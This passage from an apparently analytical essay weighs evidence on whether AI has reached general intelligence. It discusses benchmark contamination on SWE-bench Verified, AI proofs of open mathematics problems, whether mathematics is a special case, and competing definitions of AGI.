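Landgrebe and Smith reject much of this evidence because test questions and their answers leak into training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the programming benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions and so made models look worse than they were. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which inflated their scores.

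On a later version that used private code, leading models scored about 23%, while similar models scored more than 70% on the old version. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the new tasks were also longer and harder. They add that developers had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Even if ten variants were equally good, the luckiest would look better than it was.

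*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) cites a study of medical tests in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the material. A model that can answer a question without the necessary information has probably learned something about the test.

Open problems are the best evidence against leaked answers, since an answer that nobody had found could not have leaked. Weaker leaks could still have occurred. The unit distance proof relies on ideas already in the literature, though human mathematicians rely on the literature too. Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were working on related equations, used OpenAI's products. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from their use helped to improve its models, but cannot rule it out. The two groups' proofs differ significantly.

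In a rerun by another team, described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. After fifteen rounds, they had arrived at the main structure of OpenAI's solution. This counts as an independent discovery only if Gemini's training data predate the published proof.

The reply holds for mathematics but not for scores in medicine or law. Landgrebe and Smith concede that compromised tests do not show that an ability is absent.

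### Whether mathematics is a special case

Narayanan's point about feedback suggests an objection. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn which ones worked. On this view, the order of progress depends mostly on where feedback is plentiful, so it is weak evidence about computability.

Several commentators expect AI's success to extend only to problems whose answers can be checked. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics is safer from AI than mathematics, because only experiments can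 decide between theories that all make sense on paper. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

The objection is sound, and the mathematical results do not show that computers can match every human ability. But feedback is one of the practical factors, so explaining the order of progress by feedback means accepting the practical explanation. Undecidability also does not apply to planning a wedding, because a theorem can apply only to an exactly defined question, and nobody has defined a good wedding that exactly.

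A defender of undecidability would need to find an ability that people have but on which machines stalled despite ample data, quick feedback and years of serious effort. Housework does not qualify, because robots lack the data. Halting problems come close, but people also get stuck on the ones that stall machines.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think AI has already reached general intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argued this in a Nature essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and called the evidence clear. They relied largely on how well language models do on a broad range of tests, including Turing's imitation game.

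Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that this changes the meaning of the term. AGI originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argued that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that pigeons reason abstractly. In a recent comparison, language models often rated news sources as people did, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident ratings.

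The pigeon argument matters less than it may seem, because a machine that dependably does the full range of human tasks does them even if its inner process is unfamiliar. A difference in process matters when it causes failures, as it did with the news sources, so reliability is the critics' better argument.

Later results have undermined their argument about mathematics. Writing before the unit distance result, they played down AI's proofs for some of Erdős's problems because the models recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure. The obscurity objection does not apply to the unit distance problem, which Noga Alon believes every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about, or to the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

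Much of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. No single person can do everything that people can do, so a system that matches most individuals on most intellectual tasks could reasonably count as general. If AGI must handle the full range of tasks that people can do, including physical ones, it had not arrived by December 2026, since machines could not reliably clean a kitchen or finish most freelance projects. The missing abilities that critics list include keeping persistent goals, completing long tasks and working reliably in new situations, and they do not appeal to undecidability.
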